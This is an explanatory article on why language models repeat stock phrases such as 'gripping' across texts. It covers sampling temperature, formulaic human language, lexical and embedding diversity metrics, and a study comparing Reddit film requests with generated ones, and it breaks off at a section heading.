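# Stock Phrases in Language-Model Text: Why Models Repeat General Praise and How Human Writing Varies More

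## Stock phrases and how a language model writes

A stock phrase is an expression that recurs in many texts because it fits almost any subject of its kind. "Gripping", for example, can describe a thriller, a war memoir or a football match. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce such phrases when users ask them to describe a film or review a book. People use them too. Researchers compare model and human writing, usually by collecting a large set of generated texts and a set that people wrote for the same purpose.

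The following two requests for film recommendations both name *Taxi Driver* (1976) and *Joker* (2019). The first is from a Reddit user, who opens with "Movies showing extreme loneliness or depression" and asks for more films like these two that show the same thing. The second is from gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model that Yoon, He and colleagues (2024) gave the same two titles in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*. Its request is for "a gripping psychological thriller" similar to them that "delves into the mind of complex characters".

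The generated request adds almost nothing to the two titles, because anyone who knows the films already knows they are psychological thrillers about complex characters. The Reddit user gives a reason for picking them. Someone else could have picked the same pair for the squalor of the city, or because Robert De Niro is in both, and a friend with a good memory for films would answer each of these people differently.

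The generality of a description is the share of possible subjects that it fits. Suppose a catalogue holds 1,000 films, of which 300 could fairly be called gripping and 20 are about extreme loneliness. "Gripping" then has a generality of 0.3, and "about extreme loneliness" has a generality of 0.02. These numbers depend on the catalogue, since "gripping" might fit nearly every film in a catalogue of thrillers. A general description can still be true. *Taxi Driver* is gripping, and the problem with saying so, if there is one, is that the word also fits many other films.

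Population-level diversity is how much texts from many writers, or from many separate runs of a model, differ from one another. Researchers measure it by counting words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or text. Even a highly original request has no population-level diversity on its own. Yoon and colleagues connect the idea with generality, reasoning that people are free to make personal requests and that such requests vary across a population.

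### Repetition inside a text and across texts

Older language models repeated themselves much more visibly, within a single text, where any reader could see it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and had it search for a highly probable continuation. The output soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found a feedback effect behind such loops, in which each occurrence of a phrase raises the probability the model gives to that phrase occurring again.

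Repetition across texts is harder to spot than repetition within one. A model may write "gripping" once in each of 500 reviews for different users, and each review will look fine on its own. The model usually has no record of what it wrote for other users, so only someone who collects the reviews can notice the repetition.

A text can have more of one kind of repetition and less of the other, as the *Taxi Driver* pair shows. The Reddit user writes "loneliness or depression" twice in two sentences, while the generated request repeats no descriptive word. A teacher grading for varied vocabulary would probably prefer the generated request, but the human one would be easier to find again among a thousand film requests.

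The pattern continues in models newer than gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, that its GPT-6 Astra model "may use recurring phrases across sessions". The guide includes a sample instruction for reducing stock phrases, with a list of words for the model to avoid. The list includes "delve", which also appeared in the *Taxi Driver* request.

### How a model picks the next word

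A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

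Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text, so an early word such as "gripping" changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. In the paper, the tokens represent actions a customer-service system could take. The table below keeps the scores but replaces the actions with four adjectives that could follow "The film was".

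| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| tense | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| bleak | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| talky | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The table matters little for a single review, since "gripping" is a reasonable choice in every column. At the same probabilities, about 637 of 1,000 separate reviews would contain "gripping" at a temperature of 1, about 869 at 0.5 and about 453 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 1,000. "Gripping" is the most likely choice at every temperature, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises.

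Suppose also that the model has learnt human habits exactly, and that 637 out of 1,000 human reviewers would write "gripping" at this point. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then reproduces the human share. At any lower temperature, the model chooses "gripping" more often than the reviewers would, and rarer words less often. A model can therefore repeat a phrase more than people do even if it has learnt exactly how people write.

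There is no agreed best temperature. According to *Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 survey of methods for choosing tokens, developers typically find a value for each application by trial and error.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, excludes unlikely words. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. It discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and draws a token from that group. At temperature 1 (the middle column of the table) with p at 0.9, three adjectives remain and "talky" is dropped, so the probability of "gripping" rises from 0.637 to 0.649. With p at 0.8, only "gripping" and "tense" remain, and the probability of "gripping" rises to 0.759.

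Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method because the vocabulary has a long tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to turn a text into gibberish. Cutting the tail need not reduce variety much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p, uses the opening "The movie was..." as an example where many tokens remain after the cut, because so many adjectives could plausibly follow. Where the answer is "Paris" with 95% probability, almost no other tokens remain. So if a model with ordinary settings keeps calling films gripping, much of the explanation must lie in the scores it gives tokens before any are cut.

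Developers often cannot adjust these settings on the newest commercial models. OpenAI tells them to remove temperature and top-p from their requests whenever a GPT-6 model's reasoning mode is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mode cannot be turned off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set temperature or top-p can return an error. Outside researchers who want to know whether a higher temperature would produce a wider range of adjectives have to test other models.

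### Where the scores come from

The scores are a product of training, which for most assistants has three stages.

In the first stage of training, developers run a large collection of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the first line of a film request, a base model may finish the request or invent the replies underneath it.

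In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good answers, some written by people and some by other models, and train the base model further on them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much narrower range of text, made up of helpful replies in the tone the developer wants.

The third stage is preference learning. Raters commonly compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then makes answers like the chosen ones more probable, often using a scoring model trained to predict the raters' choices. The raters ordinarily don't consider whether an answer resembles those that a thousand other users received.

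All three stages adjust the same internal numbers, which determine the probabilities of tokens. The model contains no list of stock adjectives that a developer could delete. A small increase in the probability of "gripping" at the second or third stage can carry over into every conversation where the word would fit.

### How formulaic human writing is

Linguists have known for decades that people speak and write largely in ready-made sequences, collectively called formulaic language. These sequences save effort for both speaker and listener. It would therefore be a mistake to compare models with people as if people composed every sentence from scratch.

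Vilkaitė (2016), *Formulaic language is not all the same*, counted four types of formulaic language in a sample of about four million words of British English and found that they made up roughly 41% of the text. Lexical bundles accounted for 29% of all the words. These are fixed runs of three or more words that recur often across different texts, such as "in terms of" or "I think I would". A three-word run counted as a bundle if it occurred at least ten times per million words and in at least five texts. Collocations, which are pairs or triples of words that occur together more often than chance would predict ("take care", "last night"), came to about 8%. Idiomatic phrases and phrasal verbs like "give up" made up the small remainder.

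By this count, conversation was 69% formulaic, fiction 36%, academic prose 32% and newspapers 24%. Vilkaitė suggests that people talking under time pressure fall back on phrases they already know.

The measured share of prefabricated expressions also depends on how researchers define them. In *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle*, Warren and Erman (2000) analyzed 19 short extracts by hand and estimated that such expressions made up 58.6% of spoken and 52.3% of written text, as Vilkaitė reports.

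These percentages are not benchmarks for a model's output. Most lexical bundles are connecting phrases such as "in terms of", and readers don't usually mind when many reviewers use them. In human writing, the closest equivalent to a model's "gripping" is the cliché, a phrase used so often that it has gone out of fashion. Vilkaitė left clichés out of the count and notes that linguists have studied them little because overuse is difficult to establish empirically. The same difficulty applies to language models. Calling a phrase overused requires a rate to compare it with, and the sensible one is the rate at which people use the same phrase for the same task in texts of similar length.

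Human writers often repeat each other, so we need to find out how much more models do it and which phrases they repeat.

### Where the difference matters

A stock phrase often hardly matters in a single text, such as one paragraph that calls a film "gripping". Stock phrases become a problem when somebody uses many generated texts together.

Simulated users are the clearest case. These are models that a developer prompts to act as customers, usually to test another system cheaply. Yoon and colleagues study them as stand-ins for people who talk to a recommendation system, and judge them as a population because such a system has to serve many people with different tastes. In their examples, one user might just ask for a good movie, while another might ask for one that involves a lawyer or a magician and has no action scenes. Almost any popular title would satisfy the first request. If every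 simulated user sends requests like that, the developer learns nothing about how the system would handle more specific ones.

Stock phrases can also cause problems in synthetic data, which is generated text that developers use to train or test other models. If a program learns to recognise praise from generated book reviews, which often use "gripping" and "compelling", it may fail to recognise praise from a reader who writes only that she missed her bus stop because she was reading.

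Shoppers have always used reviews as a group. A shopper learns about as much from one review that calls a novel compelling as from twenty that do. Twenty reviews are more helpful for deciding whether to buy the novel when they mention details such as the slow middle chapters, the translation or what happens to a dog in the story.

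## How diversity is measured in words and in embeddings

A person can spot repetition in twenty reviews by reading them, but researchers comparing thousands of texts need a score. Of the many scores available, some count words and others compare embeddings. Two reasonable scores can rank the same two collections in opposite orders of diversity.

Four short film requests will serve as an example:

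1. A bleak, funny, romantic film
2. A funny, romantic, bleak film
3. A romantic film, bleak but funny
4. A funny, romantic film

### Counting different words

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words V divided by the total number of words N:

TTR = V / N

Each request on its own scores 1 because it doesn't repeat any words. Together, the four requests contain 20 words, but only six different ones, so the ratio for the whole set is 6/20, or 0.30. The same formula gives within-text diversity when N covers one text and across-text diversity when N covers the pooled set.

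A well-known fault of the ratio is that it falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing words such as "the", "of" and "film", and each counts as a different word only once. Under Heaps' law, a common approximation, vocabulary V grows roughly as a power of text length N, V = K × N^β, and β is often near 0.5 for English. The numbers below assume β = 0.5 and K = 7.

| Length in words | Different words | Type-token ratio |
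|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 140 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 | 280 | 0.18 |
| 6,400 | 560 | 0.09 |

The type-token ratio halves each time a text becomes four times as long, even if the writer's habits have not changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, during which the median paper grew about fourfold, from 2,704 tokens in 1982 to 10,973 in 2026. A plain type-token ratio would have falsely shown a collapse in vocabulary, so one of the study's solutions was to score only the first 1,500 tokens of each paper.

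Another solution is the moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR. It takes a window of w words, calculates the ratio inside it, moves the window along by one word, and averages the results:

MATTR = (1 / (N − w + 1)) × Σᵢ (Vᵢ / w)

Here Vᵢ is the number of different words in the window that starts at word i. A 200-word review with a 50-word window has 151 windows. Because every window has the same length, the scores of long and short reviews can be compared.

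The measure of textual lexical diversity, MTLD, works the other way round. It fixes the ratio and asks how many words it takes to get there. The software reads from the first word and recalculates the type-token ratio as it goes. When the ratio drops to 0.72, it counts one segment and starts again from the next word. It then repeats the process from the end of the text backwards:

MTLD = ½ × (N / F_forward + N / F_backward)

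F is the number of segments in each direction. A 200-word text with four segments forwards and five backwards scores ½ × (50 + 40), or 45. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of models that play patients with depression, uses MTLD only when the patient produces at least 100 tokens in a conversation, because the score is unstable below that. Most film requests and many customer reviews are therefore too short for MTLD.

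MATTR and MTLD correct for text length, but they don't measure repetition between texts. If 1,000 reviews were copies of one well-written review, their average MATTR would equal that review's score. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, avoided moving averages for this reason. They pooled all of a model's outputs, drew 40,000 items at random to reduce the effect of length, and calculated the share that were distinct. They did this for single words, word pairs and word triples, and averaged the three results.

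Word entropy adds information about how often each word occurs. If p(w) is the share of all words in the set that are the word w, then

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

The words in the four requests have an entropy of 2.48 bits. Six words used equally often would give 2.58 bits, and twenty different words would give 4.32, so the requests use a very small vocabulary almost evenly.

Entropy can reflect the overuse of one word when the type-token ratio does not. Suppose two sets of reviews each use ten different adjectives, with 100 adjective occurrences per set. In one set, every adjective occurs ten times. In the other, "gripping" occurs 91 times and the remaining nine adjectives occur once each. Both sets have a type-token ratio of 0.10, but the even set has an entropy of 3.32 bits and the "gripping" set only 0.72.

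### Overlap between texts

Counts of single words ignore order, and stock phrases are often several words long. BLEU, a score that computer scientists developed for comparing machine translations with human ones, measures how many word sequences two texts share:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the first text that also occur in the second, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to p₄ for sequences of four. B is a penalty for a first text that is shorter than the second. If the first text has c words and the second has r, B is exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

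The example requests are too short for four-word sequences, so this comparison uses sequences of up to three words. Request 4, "a funny romantic film", shares all four of its words, two of its three pairs and one of its two triples with request 2, "a funny romantic bleak film". The cube root of 1 × ⅔ × ½ is 0.69, and multiplying by the length penalty of 0.78 gives a score of 0.54. Comparing request 2 with request 4 instead gives 0.51.

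Self-BLEU is the average BLEU over all pairs of texts in a set, so a high value means low diversity. The same averaging works with other similarity scores. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) calculated each essay's average similarity to every other essay on the same topic, then averaged over all essays. Comparing essays within a topic is sensible because a set that mixes essays about taxation with essays about school uniforms will look diverse even if the writing is formulaic.

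A related score, self-repetition, comes closer to measuring what readers call stock phrases. It counts how many other texts contain each four-word sequence in a text, adds up the counts and takes the logarithm. "Delves into the mind" would raise the score each time it appeared in a response to another request.

Comparing all pairs is slow, because 1,000 texts make 499,500 pairs. Compression is a quick alternative. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing any string that has occurred before with a brief pointer to the earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one file and calculate

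compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio of original size to compressed size means more repetition. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, divide compressed size by original size, so in their results a lower ratio means more repetition. A file that shrinks from 3,000 bytes to 1,200 scores 2.5 by the first measure and 0.4 by the second.

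Gzip also detects a repeated phrase only if the earlier occurrence is within the previous 32 kilobytes, which is about 5,500 words of English or 110 reviews of 50 words. In a file of 1,000 such reviews, it would treat a phrase that occurs only in the first and last reviews as new both times.

Length also distorts the compression ratio. Shaib and colleagues compared news articles with summaries of them by people and by six models. The full articles averaged about 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62, while the human summaries averaged 52 words and had a ratio of 2.28. GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. The gap between the two kinds of human text was thus about four times the gap between the human and GPT-4 summaries. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, compression and self-BLEU still showed less diversity in the generated ones.

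Shaib and colleagues also tried replacing each word with its grammatical category before compressing the text. "A tense tale of loss" and "a tender story of love" then become the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, preposition, noun. On one of their two news collections, this score showed more differences between human and generated text than any other score they tried.

Hadad and colleagues compressed each text separately instead of pooling them. They compared human-written passages with continuations of the same openings by GPT-4o and Llama models, keeping only texts of 466 to 489 words. Word entropy was similar for people and models, but the generated texts compressed more. The GPT texts in particular used many different words but were still easy to compress, which the researchers attributed to regular structure. Among short social media posts, however, the generated ones were, if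 anything, slightly harder to compress. A single one-paragraph book review is probably too short for this method.

### Comparing embeddings

None of the scores above can tell that "gripping" and "riveting" mean nearly the same thing. Embeddings can, because they place words or texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings u and v:

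cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine diversity for a set of n embeddings is then

D = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, c)

where c, the centre, is the average of all the embeddings. The formula is the same for words and for whole texts, but the results can be very different, as the four film requests show.

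Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but suppose one has only two, with "funny" at (1, 0), "bleak" at (−1, 0) and "romantic" at (0, 1). Ignoring all other words, the centre of these three adjectives is (0, ⅓). "Romantic" points in the same direction as the centre, so its cosine similarity is 1, while "funny" and "bleak" are at right angles to it and have a similarity of 0. The average is ⅓, which makes the cosine diversity of the vocabulary 0.67. Weighting each adjective by how often it occurs lowers this slightly, to 0.63.

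We can represent each request by the average of its adjectives' vectors. Real sentence-embedding models also take word order and context into account, but the average is enough here. Requests 1, 2 and 3 contain the same three adjectives, so each has the average (0, ⅓). Request 4 doesn't contain "bleak", and its average is (0.5, 0.5). The centre of the four requests is (0.125, 0.375). The first three requests have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the centre and the fourth has 0.89, so the cosine diversity of the requests is only 0.06.

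The words are spread widely because "funny", "bleak" and "romantic" describe different qualities, but the requests are close together because nearly all of them are for a film with all three. A developer who looked only at the word embeddings would conclude that these four users have varied tastes, even though a single bleak romantic comedy would satisfy them all.

Many studies average the cosine similarity over pairs of texts instead of measuring it from a centre. Guo and colleagues do this, then convert the average to a distance and halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1. The two methods give different scores for the same texts. In a large set where every embedding has length 1 and the centre has length 0.8, the centre method gives a diversity of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and the pairwise method gives 1 − 0.8², or 0.36 before any halving. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable either,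 so a diversity of 0.2 means little without a score for human texts from the same model and formula.

### Varied essays in a uniform set

Generated texts can have a richer vocabulary than human texts when researchers score each text separately. For *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) paid 240 people to write an essay on whether broad knowledge is better than specialising in one subject, a question from an English proficiency test. Half of the participants were native speakers, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate. The researchers also gave the question 30 times to each of four ChatGPT models (3.5, 4, 4.5 and o4-mini), for a total of 120 generated essays.

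The generated essays averaged 42.99 on MATTR and the human ones 38.49. On average, each 50-word window contained about 43 different words in the generated essays and 38 or 39 in the human ones. The oldest model, ChatGPT-3.5, scored 41.28, and o4-mini scored highest, at 44.97. Among the human writers, neither education nor native language made a significant difference.

These essays also show why the length correction matters. ChatGPT-3.5's essays averaged 468 words, of which 213 were different, a plain type-token ratio of 0.46. The human essays averaged 273 words, of which 131 were different, a ratio of 0.48. By this measure, ChatGPT-3.5 would appear to have a poorer vocabulary than the human writers.

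The result may not hold for other kinds of writing. Kendro and colleagues mention earlier studies in which ChatGPT had the lower lexical diversity, including one on poetry and one on academic articles. They also point out that their participants earned a flat fee and may have hurried, which would make them unlikely to look for synonyms.

A set of generated essays can be more uniform than a set of human essays, and contain fewer different words overall, even if every generated essay has a richer vocabulary than every human one. Suppose each of 30 generated essays has 200 different words, of which 170 appear in all 30 essays and 30 appear in no other. The set then contains 170 + 30 × 30, or 1,070, different words. Suppose each of 30 human essays has 130 different words, of which 80 appear in all 30 essays and 50 appear in no other. That set contains 80 + 30 × 50, or 1,580, different words.

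Kendro and colleagues report that the standard deviation of MATTR was between 0.57 and 0.81 within each model's 30 essays, and between 1.57 and 2.09 within the human groups. Richness of vocabulary therefore varied more from person to person than between essays by the same model. This is a kind of uniformity, but essays on thirty unrelated subjects could also have equal MATTR scores, and the study did not measure how much the essays overlapped.

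*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay did. Guo and colleagues compared six models on several tasks and found almost no relation between lexical diversity and diversity of meaning, with a correlation of −0.14. A high score for lexical diversity is therefore poor evidence that a set of texts varies in meaning.

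### How well the scores match human judgement

A similarity score is useful only if it matches people's judgments of which texts are similar. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, checked this with 90 pairs of model responses. The two responses in each pair answered the same open-ended question. Three annotators from a pool of eight rated each pair on a five-point scale. They first rated overall similarity. A day later they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the responses say) and for form (layout, sentence construction and tone).

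The researchers then compared these ratings with automatic scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity of whole-response embeddings had a correlation of 0.417 with judged meaning and 0.140 with judged form, though the correlation with form was not statistically significant. BLEU had a somewhat higher correlation with judged meaning, at 0.538.

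The best result for meaning, 0.606, came from matching individual sentences, using the same embedding model but a separate embedding for each sentence. Each sentence in response A is matched to the most similar sentence in response B, and P is the average cosine similarity of these matches. The same procedure from B to A gives R, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). Two book reviews that both praise the novel's atmosphere, one for its foggy harbour and the other for its office parties, may have similar embeddings as whole texts but few matching sentences.

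A high embedding score can mislead. In one pair, both responses explain what a linear graph is in mathematics, and their embedding similarity was 0.852. One response correctly defines it as a chain of points with two ends. The other says that every point has exactly two connections, which would make it a ring, and gives an example that contradicts its own definition. The annotators gave the pair an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

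These correlations are somewhat uncertain. The annotators agreed much less about meaning than about form (0.329 against 0.606 on a standard index of agreement), and no automatic score can closely match inconsistent ratings. Qiu and colleagues had also edited some responses to change headings, lists, openings and closings while keeping the content, which would tend to lower the correlation between embeddings and form. With only 90 pairs, the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact differences between their correlations. This matters for the rest of the paper, where 18 models look more alike when compared by embeddings than by wording.

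Another criticism is that embeddings respond to style when researchers want to measure ideas. Ghods, Liu and colleagues, in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, make this criticism of embedding dispersion, the pairwise version of cosine diversity, which most studies in the field use in one form or another. Low dispersion in a set of stories may mean that the plots are similar, or only that the prose is. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that when models rewrote people's texts, style varied less from text to text while the meaning stayed the same. Researchers using an embedding measure that is sensitive to style could mistake such a change for a loss of diversity in ideas.

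Ghods and colleagues tried to remove style by having GPT-4o reduce each story to key points and then embedding those. For stories that a person had begun and a model had finished, they found no difference in diversity between the models' and the people's key points. But each model had a different human opening to work from, which favored the models in the comparison. The paper was a class project, and according to a note on its first page, the results are better evidence of flaws in the metrics than of homogenization in general. The researchers also mention that one of their embedding models reads only the first 256 tokens of a text, while the stories were 500 to 2,000 words long.

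The correlation of only 0.140 between embeddings and form doesn't rule out the claim that embeddings respond to style, because the annotators' ratings of form in Qiu and colleagues' study depended heavily on layout, especially on whether a response used lists. Across 500 pairs, embedding similarity had practically no relation to whether both responses used headings (−0.02), but a substantial one to whether they used a similar mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech (0.535). Some of that may simply be because texts that say the same things need the same kinds of words, but Ghods and colleagues' worry about prose style may still be justified.

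### Which differences count

All of these scores treat diversity as a single quantity that is good in any text. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that the differences worth measuring depend on the task. When someone asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, every answer should be the same. When someone asks how many divisors 196 has, the answers should agree but the methods may differ. For a riddle or a story, differences in plot, tone or setting are useful, while swapping synonyms matters little.

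To test this, Jain and colleagues had annotators label 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. They compared the majority labels with several automatic scores. Compression had a correlation of 0.28 with the labels, vocabulary 0.63 and embeddings 0.78. Language models given instructions on which differences mattered for each task reached 0.90 to 0.94.

The gap between embeddings and the instructed models comes partly from the scoring. The annotators and the models both labeled each pair "same" or "different", whereas embedding diversity is a continuous number. A continuous score cannot have a perfect rank correlation with a two-way label. If half the pairs are labeled "different", the maximum is about 0.87, so 0.78 is a better result than it appears. For creative writing alone, embeddings scored 0.79 and the three instructed models scored between 0.67 and 0.87. The argument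 that tasks differ does not depend on these figures, but embeddings may do nearly as well as an instructed model for stories and perhaps for reviews.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics questions and essay feedback written by models with those written by people. The models' material was 78% more similar to one another by self-BLEU and 51% more similar by embeddings. The researchers also recorded what each mathematics question asked students to do, and the models covered a narrower range. Prompts that asked for more variety mostly changed the surface of the questions. For example, an exercise about apples and one about oranges can require the same subtraction.

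Two film requests differ in a way that matters if they call for different recommendations, and two book reviews do if they mention different parts of the book or give different opinions of the same parts. Word and embedding scores measure these differences only indirectly.

### What each measure can detect

| Measure | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Reuse of words in one text or a pooled set | Whether a low score is due to repetition or to length |
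| MATTR, MTLD | A narrow vocabulary inside one text | Repetition between texts |
| Word entropy | Heavy use of a few favourite words | Repeated phrases, or synonyms |
| Self-BLEU, self-repetition | The same phrases in different texts | The same idea in other words |
| Compression ratio | Repeated strings of any kind, quickly | Paraphrase, or repeats far apart in a large file |
| Cosine diversity of words | How wide a range of meanings the vocabulary covers | Whether every text combines the same words |
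| Cosine diversity of texts | Similar texts with different wording | Small but important details, or whether style or content is the cause |
| Judgement with task instructions | Differences that matter to a user | Anything the instructions leave out |

Counting the texts that contain a stock phrase measures its repetition better than an overall diversity score does. Suppose a thousand reviews have 50 words each, and lowering the temperature raises the number that contain "gripping" from 637 to 869. The word's share of all 50,000 words rises only from 1.3% to 1.7%, so an overall score might hardly change, even though about seven in eight reviews now contain the word.

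No score in the table measures how general a text is. Suppose four users ask for "a good film", "any decent movie", "something great" and "whatever's worth watching". The requests share no words, so their type-token ratio is 1, the maximum, yet each request fits almost any popular film. Text embeddings would probably place these requests close together, but they would probably do the same with four requests for a silent film about a lighthouse keeper, which are far more specific.

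## Film requests written by people and by models

The two requests that mention *Taxi Driver* and *Joker* come from an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues compared 23,167 real film requests with the same number from each of three OpenAI models, all since retired. The two requests in each pair name the same films and have roughly the same length. Few later studies match human and generated text so closely.

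### Same films, same length

The human requests come from Reddit communities where people ask strangers what to watch. Yoon and colleagues dropped posts that were not about films, and also posts made after 2021 so that the models would know the films. They recorded the titles mentioned in each remaining request and its length in characters. They then told a model to "Generate a movie recommendation request" of about the same length that mentioned those titles but did not ask for those films. One prompt listed *Oldboy* (2003) and *Memento* (2000) and set a target of 374 characters.

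The models were gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4 and the older text-davinci-003, all at their default temperatures. The prompt for this task gave them no name, age or personality, so any variety had to come from the titles, the target length and the random choice of tokens.

| Writer | Request-embedding diversity | Word-embedding diversity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.391 | 0.427 | 0.65 |
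| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.295 | 0.433 | 0.50 |
| gpt-4 | 0.300 | 0.436 | 0.61 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.288 | 0.418 | 0.49 |

The request embeddings, which compare whole requests, give the clearest result. On this measure, even gpt-4, the most varied of the three models, scored 23% lower than people. Yoon and colleagues also grouped the requests by word entropy and found the models less diverse than people in every group, especially the lowest-entropy group, which contains very short requests.

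Word embeddings show almost no difference between people and models. Only two of the three models score higher than people, by 0.006 and 0.009, though Yoon and colleagues write that the models in general do. They report no margin of error. The models' vocabulary probably covers about as wide a range of meanings as people's does, but their requests can still be much alike, as with the "bleak", "funny" and "romantic" ones.

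### The phrases that came back

Yoon and colleagues repeatedly found the expressions "gripping", "mind-bending", "compelling" and "keeps me on the edge of my seat" in the generated requests. In their second pair of requests, one by a Reddit user and one by gpt-3.5-turbo, both name *Memento* and *Fight Club* (1999). The Reddit user wants films about "conspiracies, lies, and finding the truth", preferably with big plot twists. The generated request is for "mind-bending thrillers" with "gripping plots that leave me questioning reality". The model had also used "gripping" for *Taxi Driver* and *Joker*.

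The difference is easiest to see in the shortest requests. People wrote "Space movies?", "Rock climbing movies", "Movies about alcoholism" and "Movies about nihilism". The model gpt-3.5-turbo produced "Movie recs?" and "Need movie recs!!", gpt-4 produced "Got recs?", and text-davinci-003 produced "Recommend a movie" and "Recommend me!". Only one of the printed examples from the models, "Cheerful movies?", narrows the choice. Length doesn't explain the difference, since "Space movies?" is four characters shorter than "Recommend a movie".

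However, none of these short requests names a film, so the prompts for the generated ones presumably had an empty list of titles and a target length of about a dozen characters. "Got recs?" is a reasonable response to such a prompt.

### What the models were not given

The longer requests have a milder form of the same problem. Reddit users start with a wish and pick titles to explain it. One user, who had been in trouble with the law, wanted a film about things getting better and wrote "no comedies please". The models received only the titles and had to invent a reason for asking. Some of the gap between the human and model requests may therefore come from the models having no wish to express.

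A fairer test would give people the models' prompt. If a thousand volunteers had to write a request around two films someone else had chosen, quite a few might settle for "a gripping psychological thriller". Alternatively, researchers could tell the model what the Reddit user wanted and see whether the stock phrases disappeared. Yoon and colleagues did neither, though they report that trying various other prompts to get more diverse requests made no significant difference. Their choice makes sense because they wanted simulated users who could stand in for a new population, and a developer who has to write out what each user wants saves little work by using a model.

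The type-token ratios are harder to defend. Yoon and colleagues read them as evidence that models reuse the same words across requests, but they do not say whether they pooled the requests before calculating the ratio. A pooled ratio of 0.65 is practically impossible for a set this large. Even if the requests averaged only 20 words, the pool would contain about 463,000 words, and about 300,000 of them would have to be distinct.

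They may instead have averaged the ratios of the individual requests, which would stay the same even if "gripping" appeared in every one. In the *Taxi Driver* pair, the model's request has the higher ratio, with 24 distinct words out of 25, counting years as words, compared with 21 out of 27 for the Reddit user's. An average of 0.50 also seems too low for texts this short. A request of 374 characters has only about 65 words, and the ChatGPT-3.5 essays that Kendro and colleagues collected had a ratio nearly as high even though they were seven times as long. Because the method isn't stated, this column is poor evidence of reuse across requests.

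The main finding does not depend on the type-token ratio, because the request embeddings compare one request with another. But Reddit users differ a good deal in slang, punctuation and how much of their lives they describe, so some of the 23% may reflect style rather than what the requests are for.

The list of stock phrases comes from manual inspection, and the paper contains no counts, so readers cannot tell whether "gripping" occurs in 5% of the generated requests or in half of them, or how often Reddit users write it.

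The evidence also covers only films. Peer reviewers objected to this before publication, according to *Meta Review of Paper674 by Area Chair CZGq* (2024), from ACL ARR, a reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences. One noted that the request task used a single dataset and suggested existing collections of book and music requests. Yoon and colleagues agreed that a second domain would help, but replied that extracting titles from forum posts is expensive. They had considered ReDial, a set of film conversations between paid workers, but its messages average about seven words and nobody has marked which ones are requests.

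### Opinions, favourite films and feedback

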